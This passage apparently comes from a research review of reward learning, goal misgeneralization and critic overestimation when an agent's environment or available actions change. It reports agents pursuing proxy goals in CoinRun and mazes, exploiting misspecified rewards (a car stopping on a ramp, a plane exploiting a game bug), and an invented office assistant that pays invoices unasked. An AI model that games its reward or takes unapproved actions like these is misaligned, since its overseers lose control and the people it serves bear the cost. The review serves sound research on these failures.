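The matrix H_P measures how strongly the best behavior in P depends on each part of the reward, and H is the sum of these matrices over all the demonstrations so far. The gain is high when good behavior in P depends on parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations barely revealed. The learner requests its next demonstration in the environment with the highest gain. The gain also limits how badly the current reward could do in P, so this is the environment with the weakest guarantee.

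Villin and colleagues prove that after the first phase, the worst loss across the list falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the list affects only the first phase. For an environment not on the list, the bound has a second term that more demonstrations can't reduce. This term depends on how heavily good behavior in that environment relies on parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals. For example, if every machine on the list lights its green lamp half the time, more demonstrations won't reveal which lamp the expert prefers.

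The experiments used sets of 100 random mazes. A version of the method without the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The full method, which is the version the theorem covers, took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with that version. The learner often chose mazes where walls blocked off every goal. The expert wandered at random in those mazes, which showed that no reachable square was worth more than any other.

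In another test, the learner received 100 demonstrations from a varied set of environments, and the researchers measured its worst loss across 1,000 new ones. The loss was 0.126 for the version without the first phase, 0.136 for the full method, 0.196 for taking the environments in turn, and 0.244 for learning from a single environment. Choosing environments carefully therefore reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. It made no difference when all the available environments revealed the same information. The environments in these tests were tiny, with at most 49 situations, and the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

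### Do the results apply to comparisons?

Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, not demonstrations. Comparisons can have the same blind spot, depending on what the raters see. A rater who sees one episode that ended with a green lamp and another that ended with a red lamp can compare the lamps directly. But if the rater has to compare pressing the button with walking away before either lamp lights, the answer reflects only the average value of the two outcomes.

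Comparisons of email drafts are mostly of the second kind. Raters who saw a draft containing the word "approved" judged it only as a message. If new accounting software later treats that word as an order to pay, the reward model will still give the draft the same score. A reward model that scores actions without seeing their results is partly a critic, because its scores include what the raters expected to happen next.

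*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) analyzes demonstrations and comparisons together. Each piece of feedback rules out some reward functions, and any of those left could be the true one. Comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model reveal only differences in total reward, so many reward functions usually remain, and most current methods pick one of them arbitrarily.

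Lazzati and Metelli would instead choose the plan with the smallest worst-case loss across the remaining rewards. Suppose only "green 2, red 0" and "green 0, red 2" remain, and the agent can now choose the lamp. Choosing green could lose 2 compared with the best choice, whereas picking a lamp at random loses 1 on average under either reward. The cautious agent therefore picks at random, as the old machine did, and does not use its new ability to choose. If a loss of 1 is unacceptable, its developers need more feedback. So far, Lazzati and Metelli have an algorithm only for the narrower problem of estimating how much better one given policy is than another.

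Comparisons have a clear advantage over demonstrations because people can judge events the agent can't yet bring about. Before anyone connects the bank account, the office manager could say whether the assistant should pay an unfamiliar invoice or ask first. A result of Skalse and Abate's implies that, in principle, enough such comparisons would determine how the reward ranks policies after the environment changes. If two rewards agree about every possible gamble over complete histories, they also rank policies identically under any dynamics, provided the discount factor stays the same. But real raters can compare only a small sample of histories, and they have to imagine the consequences correctly.

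### Actions that nobody has demonstrated

The theorems about experts also assume that all the environments have the same situations and actions. Rolland and colleagues' formula needs the probability that the expert takes each action, and that probability doesn't exist for a payment the expert had no way to make. One could instead treat the missing tool as an action that always existed but did nothing. Connecting the bank account then changes the dynamics, and Skalse and Abate's theorem leaves the reward unconstrained when the dynamics change.

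A learned reward is more likely to carry over to new options if it depends only on known features of the outcome. If demonstrations have already shown the value of lighting each lamp, an agent can correctly value a new way of lighting the green one. Rolland and colleagues found a similar benefit in a model of a company's investment decisions. Random changes in productivity made the reward impossible to identify in general, but it could be identified exactly once they assumed it was a weighted sum of three accounting quantities.

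Such an assumption helps only if it is true and the weights can be inferred from the data. For example, the right reward for a bank payment depends on whether the manager authorized it and whether the invoice is genuine. If neither affected the choices in the training data, a reward that gives both no weight fits the data as well as the right one.

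## Experiments that change the surroundings of a trained agent

The theorems about changed environments leave open whether ordinary training produces agents with badly wrong goals. Researchers can find out by training a small agent in one set of video-game levels and testing it in levels where they have moved something. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) first demonstrated goal misgeneralization in such tests.

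In nearly all of these experiments, the agent keeps the same moves and only the layout around it changes, so the results are indirect evidence about an agent that gains a new tool.

### A coin, some cheese and too many keys

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. Nothing else earns points. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing a few of them.

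When the researchers put the coin in a random place, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still coping with the enemies and obstacles. It picked up the coin somewhat more often than an agent that could not see coins would have by accident, so the coin still had some influence. The reward function did not cause this failure, since it rewarded the agent only for getting the coin.

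A second game puts a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. In another version, the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The researchers then replaced it with a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent had to choose between the old color and the old shape. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 tests, not counting cases where the only path to the gem led through the red line. Neither choice is a mistake under the training reward, because the goal in training was always both yellow and a line.

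In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

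Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. It compares the hypothesis that an agent is heading for a particular square with the hypothesis that it is following a fixed rule that reacts to whatever is in front of it. They tested the method on paths they constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a path that led to the goal's old position, and about 7% to a path that wandered until it happened on a familiar route. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

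### The critic and the wall

Each of these agents has an actor and a critic. To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues recorded its predictions of future reward for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

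In training, a coin was always within reach when the agent got to the end wall, so a critic that responded to the wall could predict the reward as well as one that responded to the coin. The researchers also traced which parts of the image affected the critic's prediction. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, though they couldn't rule out that the coin had some effect.

They then changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. In a typical run, the critic's prediction peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. If the actor were seeking the states the critic scored highest, it would stop at the wall or come back after passing through. Instead, it walked through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Neither the critic's high scores at the wall nor the actor's movement to the right matched the designers' goal,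 which was for the agent to get the coin.

The critic helps to train the actor only by giving PPO, the training algorithm, a standard of comparison. If the critic predicts 8 points, PPO makes the agent's recent moves more likely when the agent goes on to earn 10, and less likely when it earns 5. PPO makes these comparisons only in situations that come up in training. Moving right had regularly led to reward, and no training level let the agent go beyond the wall, so the actor had no occasion to learn to stop there. After training, the critic's predictions no longer affect the actor's moves.

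A critic's ranking therefore does not always govern behavior. A learned score does determine what happens in simonskade's imaginary chatbot, in a planner like PlaNet and in best-of-N sampling, so for these systems it makes sense to ask which new option would score highest. For an agent trained with PPO, the answer could be misleading in either direction. Langosco and colleagues point out that the actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true values. The critic could also give some option an absurdly high score without the actor ever trying it, much as a person may never try heroin.

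The disagreement might shrink if the agent kept learning in the new levels. Past the wall, the critic's prediction fell and no reward arrived, so PPO would normally make those moves less likely. The critic's ranking, along with any mistakes in it, would then start to influence behavior in the new levels.

The actor and critic disagreed even though they shared most of their image-processing network, with separate layers only on top. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that when the two have separate networks, they extract different kinds of information from the environment. The actor benefits from information that stays the same across levels. An actor and critic with separate networks may therefore disagree even more.

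The passable wall is also the only test in this group that let the agent reach a new area. The agent's available actions stayed the same, but the dynamics changed so that pressing "right" at the wall now took it through. The actor went there immediately, even though nothing in the critic's output indicated that it was worth going.

### Color, shape and luck

The 89% result suggests that such agents choose objects more by color than by shape. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. They first noticed that the original test was flawed because the game shrinks each image before the agent sees it, which made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about 20% of the time. After they redrew the objects to remove this difference, most agents still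 preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

However, many agents chose the line over the gem when the line was green. The agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line mainly through the green grid would tend to go for a green line, while one that relied on the red grid would tend to go for the yellow gem. Which grid an agent used was arbitrary, because the agents' training differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels.

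Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A developer who tests a single trained agent may therefore learn little about what repeating the training would produce.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than color, the opposite of the original result. They used a different maze and different objects. They trained 12 agents, each to seek one object, such as a red cross, and then retrained copies of each on eight second goals, for 108 agents in all. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including some with colors or shapes that did not appear in training.

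The choices were surprisingly orderly, given that nothing in training had required the agents to rank unfamiliar objects consistently. For each agent, Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to fit a score for every object, with the same logistic formula as reward models. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. A consistent ranking can still be wrong, but researchers can measure it and try to predict it.

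Brown and Young predict the agent's choices by treating an object's score as the sum of scores for its color and shape. Training on a goal object raises that object's score to a target by changing the scores of its features. For example, suppose that all features start at 0, the target is 4, and color and shape learn equally fast. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" 2 points each. If the next goal is a black cross, it already has 2 points from its shape, so "black" and "cross" gain only 1 each. The agent now scores a red diamond at 2 and a black diamond at 1, so it would choose the red one about 73% of the time, even though its latest goal was black.

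Real agents showed both effects in this example. Values from the first stage persisted through the second, and a feature the agent already valued slowed the learning of a new one. A fuller version of the model, fitted only to agents with one stage of training, also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order explains only a small part of the differences in preferences. Brown and Young trained each agent with one random seed. This is a weakness given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, but the many combinations of goals partly make up for it.

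If more complex systems behave similarly, retraining an assistant after connecting it to a bank account may not erase what it learned before.

### Adding levels where the two goals differ

An obvious remedy is to include some training levels where the proxy fails. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved generalization, and larger shares helped more. This worked less well in the maze, where they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

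This remedy requires someone to notice what needs to vary. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used the language model GPT-4 Turbo for this, showing it examples of the mouse's behavior and asking how the training might go wrong. In 80% of queries, its responses included the problem that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart. They then had GPT-4 Turbo compare pairs of the mouse's paths in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to finish training the mouse in the original mazes.

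The mouse generalized better for seven sizes of the cheese's training region and no worse for three others. It did not improve when the cheese was always in exactly the same corner. In those mazes, reaching the corner always means reaching the cheese, so even a perfect reward model gives the mouse no incentive to change its behavior.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, looked for a way to find the important levels automatically. They use *regret*, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result in a given level:

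regret = best possible expected reward − the agent's expected reward

Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, while a perfect mouse averages 1. Training is never exact, and if it can stop at any mouse whose average is within 0.01 of the best, it may stop at the corner-seeking one. If the cheese is away from the corner in 95% of the mazes the corner-seeking mouse meets later, its average falls to 0.05. The first theorem generalizes this example and shows that ordinary training can end with such an agent, but it does not show that training will.

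*Minimax regret* training instead assumes an adversary that picks the mazes where the agent's regret is highest. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary picks only those mazes, which raises the mouse's average regret from 0.01 to 1. A mouse that always reaches the cheese has a regret of 0 in every maze.

The second theorem is that an agent within 0.01 of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within 0.01 of the best average reward, whatever mix of the available mazes it later meets. This holds because an agent that can see which maze it is in can, in principle, do as well as possible in every one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0.

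An adversary that looked for low reward instead of high regret would be less useful. It could pick mazes where walls block off the cheese, since every agent scores 0 there, but the mouse would learn nothing from them. Regret in those mazes is 0, so an adversary that looks for high regret doesn't pick them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this approach with *domain randomization*, which draws training levels at random from a fixed mix. They tried two kinds of adversary. One stores levels where the agent seems to have high regret and trains the agent on them again, and the other also edits levels to make similar ones.

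In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, domain randomization needed the cheese to be elsewhere in about 10% of training levels to succeed. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. Domain randomization also needed about 10% in a version of Keys and Chests, but only 1% in a maze where the cheese usually sat on a dish.

The regret-based methods differed in how well they could estimate the best possible result. When a separate program calculated it exactly, the editing adversary prevented goal misgeneralization in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. A more practical method uses the agent's best result so far in that level as the estimate. With this method, the editing adversary did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests. The agent rarely does well by chance when chests are scarce, so its best result so far is a poor guide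 to what is possible.

The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose, all of which have the same set of actions. For it to cover an assistant that has never had a bank account, the levels would need to include a simulated one. The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels. If developers used a learned reward model that overrated immediate payment, an assistant that asked its manager first would appear to have high regret. The adversary would then pick more cases like that, and training would push the assistant to pay without asking.

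### Robots with new objects and new layouts

Two robotics studies from 2026 kept a learned reward fixed and tested it on new scenes. The robot arm had the same range of movement throughout, so again the change was in its surroundings.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) starts with a person showing a robot how to pack a paintbrush. The robot might learn a reward for packing paintbrushes when the person wanted it to pack art supplies. GIFT uses a language model to infer the purpose of the demonstrations by comparing them with ordinary movements. When a new object appears, the language model either matches it to a training object with the same role or marks it as irrelevant. If it matches modeling clay to the paintbrush, the old reward scores the clay as though it were a paintbrush.

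The researchers tested this on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects. They measured how often the resulting scores picked, from a pair of movements, the one the person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7% on placing a mug and sweeping up a spill. The other methods also matched new objects to old ones, but they used appearance, name, or a language model's common sense without an inferred purpose. Matching by appearance or name can confuse a toothbrush with a paintbrush. In tests with a real robot arm, GIFT also favored packing the clay and storing a phone as a valuable.

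In this study, the ranking still applied to new options because the language model matched them to old ones, so the result depends on those matches. Amin and colleagues note that the language model may infer a purpose that is too broad or too narrow, and that GIFT does not yet abstain when the inference is uncertain. An object that matters for a reason absent from the demonstrations, such as a leaking bottle, might have no match and be treated as irrelevant.

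They also prove that translation changes a score only slightly if the new objects are similar enough to their counterparts. But the proof compares the translated score with the old reward's untranslated score, which they considered unreliable. A small difference would not show that either score matches what the person wants.

In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to build a reward that depends less on appearance. Their system, FLORA, tracks how the gripper and the relevant objects move relative to one another. A language model writes short programs that turn these movements into a progress score, and a numerical search adjusts the programs to fit five demonstrations.

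For each of eight simulated tasks, the researchers collected ten successful attempts, ten partly successful ones and ten random ones. They compared FLORA's ranking of the attempts with the ranking from the simulator's own reward, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Test | FLORA | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Object and gripper moved 40 cm | 0.57 | 0.40 |
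| Camera turned by 30 degrees | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Objects with new colors and sizes | 0.53 | 0.45 |

The rankings therefore carried over partly, with a clear loss in every new setting. FLORA was still useful on a real robot. The researchers learned a reward from five demonstrations of opening a box, then used it to train the robot for 30 minutes in each altered scene. Out of 20 attempts per scene, the robot opened the box 20 and 19 times in two new positions (10 and 0 with the strongest alternative reward), 15 times with a very different camera angle (2 with the alternative), and 18 and 17 times with two new boxes (0 for both with the alternative).

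One reason a mediocre ranking can be good enough is that FLORA's score doesn't define success. The robot gets a separate reward of 1 for completing the task, and FLORA adds a bonus for progress at each step:

bonus = γ × (progress score after the step) − (progress score before it)

If we ignore the discount factor γ, a robot that raises its progress score from 0 to 0.6 and then lets it fall back to 0 gains 0.6 and loses 0.6, so it can't profit by going back and forth. Bonuses of this form leave the best policy unchanged, however bad the progress score is. A poor score can still slow learning, for example by penalizing a robot that has to pull out a jammed peg before trying again. The protection against bad scores also depends on a reliable signal of success, and engineers can check whether a box is open more easily than whether an office assistant was right to pay an invoice.

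The researchers also varied the demonstrations for a task that involves pulling a lever. When the five demonstrations covered the full range of positions, the rank correlation in shifted positions was 0.92. It fell to 0.71 when the demonstrations covered half the range, and to 0.17 when they covered an eighth. In the original positions, the three correlations were 0.88, 0.92 and 0.89, so a developer who checked only those positions would not have seen that the reward learned from the narrowest demonstrations would fail when the objects moved.

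## Experiments that give small agents more ways to act

Moving a coin can reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal, but not what the agent would do with a new ability. An agent's success with one kind of change is weak evidence that it will cope with another. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested three standard training algorithms in small grid worlds and found that their ranking depended on which part of the environment changed. The five things the paper lists as able to change include the starting position and the reward, but not the set of available actions.

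### Stronger agents with the same flawed score

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the closest controlled test of what happens when an agent becomes more capable. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: driving cars on a highway, setting social-distancing rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained agents of different abilities on each proxy and measured the true reward.

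The experiments mainly varied the size of the agent's networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. As the networks grew, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it fell suddenly.

| Task | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One of the sudden falls came from the ramp-blocking behavior that Laidlaw and colleagues later studied, in a task where the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp.

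An invented example shows why stopping scores well. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway at 30 meters per second. If the agent's car merges, all 20 slow to 27, so the average is 27. If it stops, the average is (19 × 30 + 0) / 20 = 28.5. The proxy is higher when the car stops, even though the people in it never arrive.

A developer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen a car that merged properly. Checking that the proxy and the true reward were correlated would not have been enough either, because Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most of their cases, including ones where the true reward fell. The correlation was lower for fully trained agents than for agents early in training.

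### Finer control and better information

In another test, on a traffic task, the researchers rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, then made the step smaller. With finer control, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell.

Halving the step leaves every old acceleration available, so the agent could have kept driving as before. But if two ways of driving score equally on the proxy, training on it does not favor the better one. In the first section's terms, new options made the top choice worse even though the proxy score hardly rose.

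Better information had a similar but smaller effect. In the epidemic task, testing more of the population gave the agent more accurate data on the disease. Its proxy reward stayed about the same, while the true reward fell slightly.

Greater ability can also help, as it did in the game Riverraid. One proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and so passed more checkpoints, which earned points. However, some agents found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on. With the other proxy, which penalized jerky movement too little, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

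Two of the five failures depend on whose values define the true reward. In the epidemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as worse because strict rules are unpopular when there is no visible illness. In the diabetes task, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the true reward is the total cost to a patient with little money. Many people would prefer the larger network in both cases, so these failures are less clear than the stopped car.

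These experiments show that an agent with more ability can exploit a flaw that a weaker agent didn't exploit. They differ from connecting a bank account to a finished assistant, because the researchers trained a separate agent at each level of ability, with its full set of actions from the start. People also wrote the proxies, so the results don't show how a learned reward model would score an unfamiliar action.

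Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. They measured how often each detector gave a bad policy a higher suspicion score than a good one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. One detector scored 89% on a highway bottleneck but 45% in the epidemic. Another scored 88% in the epidemic but 57% in one of the merging tasks. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies. A new tool would make detection even harder, because a trusted policy that never had the tool gives no example of its proper use.

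### How a critic comes to overrate an action nobody tried

A learned critic has to extrapolate when it scores an unfamiliar action, whereas a hand-written proxy still applies the rule its author wrote. Researchers have studied this extrapolation most closely in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behavior and can't try actions itself.

The critic in these systems gives each action a in a situation s a score Q(s, a), which is its prediction of the total future reward. Training moves that score towards a target:

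target = r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all available actions a′)

Here r is the reward that followed the action, s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. The target depends partly on the critic's own predictions, which is called *bootstrapping*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the highest score may belong to an action that never occurs in the record at s′, so no data can correct that score.

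Suppose a company trains an assistant's critic on the archive of a clerk who never had access to the bank account. The assistant can take one of three actions when an invoice is open. The numbers are invented.

| Action | In the archive? | True value | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the manager | Yes | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Forward to accounts | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pay at once | No | −5.0 | 3.0 |

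One step earlier, the clerk could either open the email or leave it for a colleague. Leaving it is worth 2.0. Opening it brings no reward by itself but leads to the invoice. With γ = 0.9, opening the email is really worth 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8, so leaving it is better. The update works as follows:

1. The critic scores all three actions at the invoice, including the payment that the clerk never made.
2. The maximum picks out the payment, because 3.0 is the highest score.
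3. The target for opening the email becomes 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.7, and training moves the score for opening towards it.

The critic now ranks opening the email above leaving it, although the archive contains many examples of both, because an error about one new action has reversed the order of these two old ones. A fixed scoring function guarantees that the order of old actions stays the same, but training a critic with a new action available can change it. An agent that followed these scores would open the email and pay, for a true value of 0.9 × (−5.0) = −4.5.

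If the critic had instead scored the payment too low, at −8.0, the maximum would not have selected it and the target would have been correct. Mistakes therefore don't cancel out, because taking the maximum tends to select overestimates, just as the best of a thousand noisy scores tends to be too high. Bootstrapping then passes these overestimates back to earlier decisions.

An agent that can act can correct an overrated action's score by trying the action, receiving a poor reward and lowering the score. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, note that this optimism can be useful because it leads the agent to explore where it knows least. But an agent using a bank account has to make a real payment to find out that it overrated that action.

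### The hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues showed how serious the problem was with a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. They used DDPG, an algorithm that trains the actor directly to choose actions that the critic scores highly. A DDPG actor is guided only by the critic's scores, whereas the CoinRun agent could walk past the situations its critic scored highest.

The most informative test used two agents with the same algorithm. One controlled the robot, and both learned from everything the robot did. The agent that only watched did much worse in every trial, and its critic's scores were unstable, while those of the agent in control stayed steady. The watching agent could not act on its own mistakes and find out what happened.

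Better demonstrations didn't solve the problem. When the researchers trained an agent on a million steps from an expert, it soon chose actions the expert never took, its critic's scores grew out of control, and it failed to learn the task. The expert took few bad actions, so the critic had little evidence of which actions were bad. Training on a large and varied record also left the agent's scores unstable.

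*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same weakness in several Atari games, where standard algorithms did worse than the policy that had collected the data. Giving some records more weight cannot fix this because, as *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) points out, no weighting can supply an action missing from the data.

As a remedy, Fujimoto and colleagues proposed restricting the critic's choice to actions similar to those in the record. They proved that, in a simple setting where each action has only one possible result, this method performs at least as well as the policy that produced the record. But an assistant restricted in this way would never make a bank payment if the record contained nothing similar.

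### Top scores at the edge of the range

A later paper, *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), trained critics on records of simulated robots and then searched for the action with the highest score in each situation. Each action is a list of motor commands, and its size can range from 0 to 1.

In four datasets, the recorded actions had an average size between 0.62 and 0.84, while the actions the critics scored highest averaged between 0.95 and 0.99. Layer normalization, a common way of stabilizing the network, barely changed this.

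This happens because these networks tend to extrapolate in a straight line beyond their data. If stronger pushes earned slightly more reward in the data, the network predicts that the strongest possible push will earn the most. This is a small, measurable version of the geometric argument for extreme strategies. The extremes are modest, however, because the robot had no way to do anything stranger than push as hard as its motors allow.

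The paper's remedy is to train the critic to give very low scores to impossible actions, such as pushes a hundred times stronger than the motors can produce, so the scores must start to fall somewhere beyond the data. The method also multiplies all rewards by a large number. Together with layer normalization, this makes the network treat unfamiliar actions as less similar to familiar ones.

Overestimation was still an active research problem in 2026. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes computing the targets from actions for which the critic's estimates are less uncertain. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes two common strategies: keeping the actor close to the recorded actions and making the critic pessimistic about other actions.

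### What pessimism costs

The best-known pessimistic method comes from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It lowers the scores of actions that the new policy favors and raises the scores of actions in the record. If the critic could adjust every score separately, one update would give

score = target − α × (p_new / p_data − 1)

where p_new is how often the new policy chooses the action, p_data is how often it occurs in the record, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose α is 0.1 and the new policy chooses an action half the time. If the record does too, the score doesn't change. If the action makes up only 5% of the record, its score falls by 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9.

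Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough α, the critic does not overestimate the new policy's average value. Their method often earned two to five times as much reward as earlier ones. On several sets of human demonstrations, it was the only method tested that beat copying the demonstrators. The proofs assume that every action occurs at least occasionally in each recorded situation, so they don't cover a tool that nobody has used.

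The formula also has a drawback. The deduction grows without limit as p_data approaches zero, and it is the same for good and bad actions. An assistant trained this way would avoid paying a fraudster, but would also avoid paying a genuine invoice that the manager had approved. Pessimism is meant only to make the agent's top choice acceptable, and it sacrifices extended agreement.

Conservative Q-learning can penalize even actions that appear in the recorded data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested the method on mixtures of expert and random behavior for two simulated robots. Performance fell as the share of random behavior rose. Based on the formula, this may be because the expert's actions became rarer, so choosing them carried a larger penalty.

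*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* openly accepts this drawback. It argues that because a network has no information about what happens outside its data, the scores there should stay below the best score within the data. In its toy example, the formula that generated the data makes value rise steadily with distance from the center, but the network is trained only on points near the center. The best actions are therefore at the edge, and a pessimistic critic would miss them.

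### Adding actions to a trained agent

Very few experiments give a trained agent new actions and then measure what its critic does. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) used a 9-by-9 grid where reaching the goal earned 100 points. The agent stored a separate score for every action in every square. After 300 episodes, it gained a "jump" action that made a shorter route possible, and the score for jumping started at zero in every square.

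The standard agent kept to its old route because by then it rarely tried actions at random, and the new action's starting score of zero was lower than the scores it had learned on the way to the goal. This is an example of the outdated critic described in the mathematics of changed environments. A second agent went back to choosing at random when the new action became available, and it found the better route. An office agent that explored this way would make random payments.

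A new action's starting score strongly affects how soon the agent tries it. If every reward in a task were a penalty, the known actions would all have negative scores, so a new action at zero would rank highest and the agent would try it immediately. *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (2025) instead gives new actions random starting values in the network, freezes the values for old ones, and then continues training. With either method, the new action's starting score depends on the programmer's choice or on chance.

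In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) had more success with a real motorized cart that has to swing a pole upright and balance it. They trained a critic with three actions, which set the cart's target speed to −300, 0 or 300. They then used the critic with 33 speeds, from −500 to 500, without further training.

The controller used both the gentler and the stronger speeds sensibly. Its average balancing error fell from 1.24 to 0.77 degrees, and it steadied the pole in 64 steps on average instead of 71. But it was less reliable, and in one run the cart briefly left its target area and the pole dropped for a full extra swing. After more training with the new speeds and several changes to the cost function, the error fell to 0.54 degrees and the time to 46 steps.

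This worked because the critic receives the speed as a number, so it can extrapolate in a straight line from 300 to 500. The same kind of extrapolation led other critics to favor actions at the edge of their range, but here those actions were useful. A network with a separate output for each action would have learned nothing about the new ones. The evidence comes from five test runs of a single controller, and it may not apply when the new action is of a different kind, as when an agent that sends emails becomes able to make bank payments.

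Lange and colleagues also removed the two strongest actions from the final controller. It balanced the pole just as well but needed 82 steps to steady it, more than the original controller with three actions. Its scores were still based on the strong actions being available later. A critic can therefore be out of date after an agent loses an action as well as after it gains one.

For less similar actions, an agent needs a description of what each action does. *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a policy that receives such descriptions as input. A separate network learns these descriptions from observations of each action, and the policy trains with a different random selection of actions each time, so it can't rely on a fixed list. But the assistant could not learn from a description of what a payment does whether its manager wants it to make one.

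Neither the grid experiment nor the cart experiment used a reward learned from human judgments. Both test whether a critic can track a reward that was correct throughout, which is the easier half of the problem.

### Discounting doubtful rewards

A less drastic form of pessimism lowers a score only where there is a sign that it is unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains five critics and also collects reward estimates from three simulated annotators. The agent then ranks actions by

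adjusted score = average score / (1 + λU)

where U combines the disagreement among the critics with the disagreement among the annotators, and λ sets how much it matters. Suppose λ is 1 and the assistant scores an immediate payment at 3.0 and asking the manager at 2.0. If U is 2 for the payment and 0.1 for asking, the adjusted scores are 1.0 and 1.82, so the assistant asks.

In a 10-by-10 grid with a goal and three traps that gave a misleading reward, a standard agent visited the traps about 4,290 times over its last 100 episodes. The cautious agent visited them 274 times, a fall of 94%. Conservative Q-learning did no better than the standard agent, with about 4,370 visits. This is probably because it is pessimistic only about unfamiliar actions, and the agent had already visited the traps and received the misleading reward many times.

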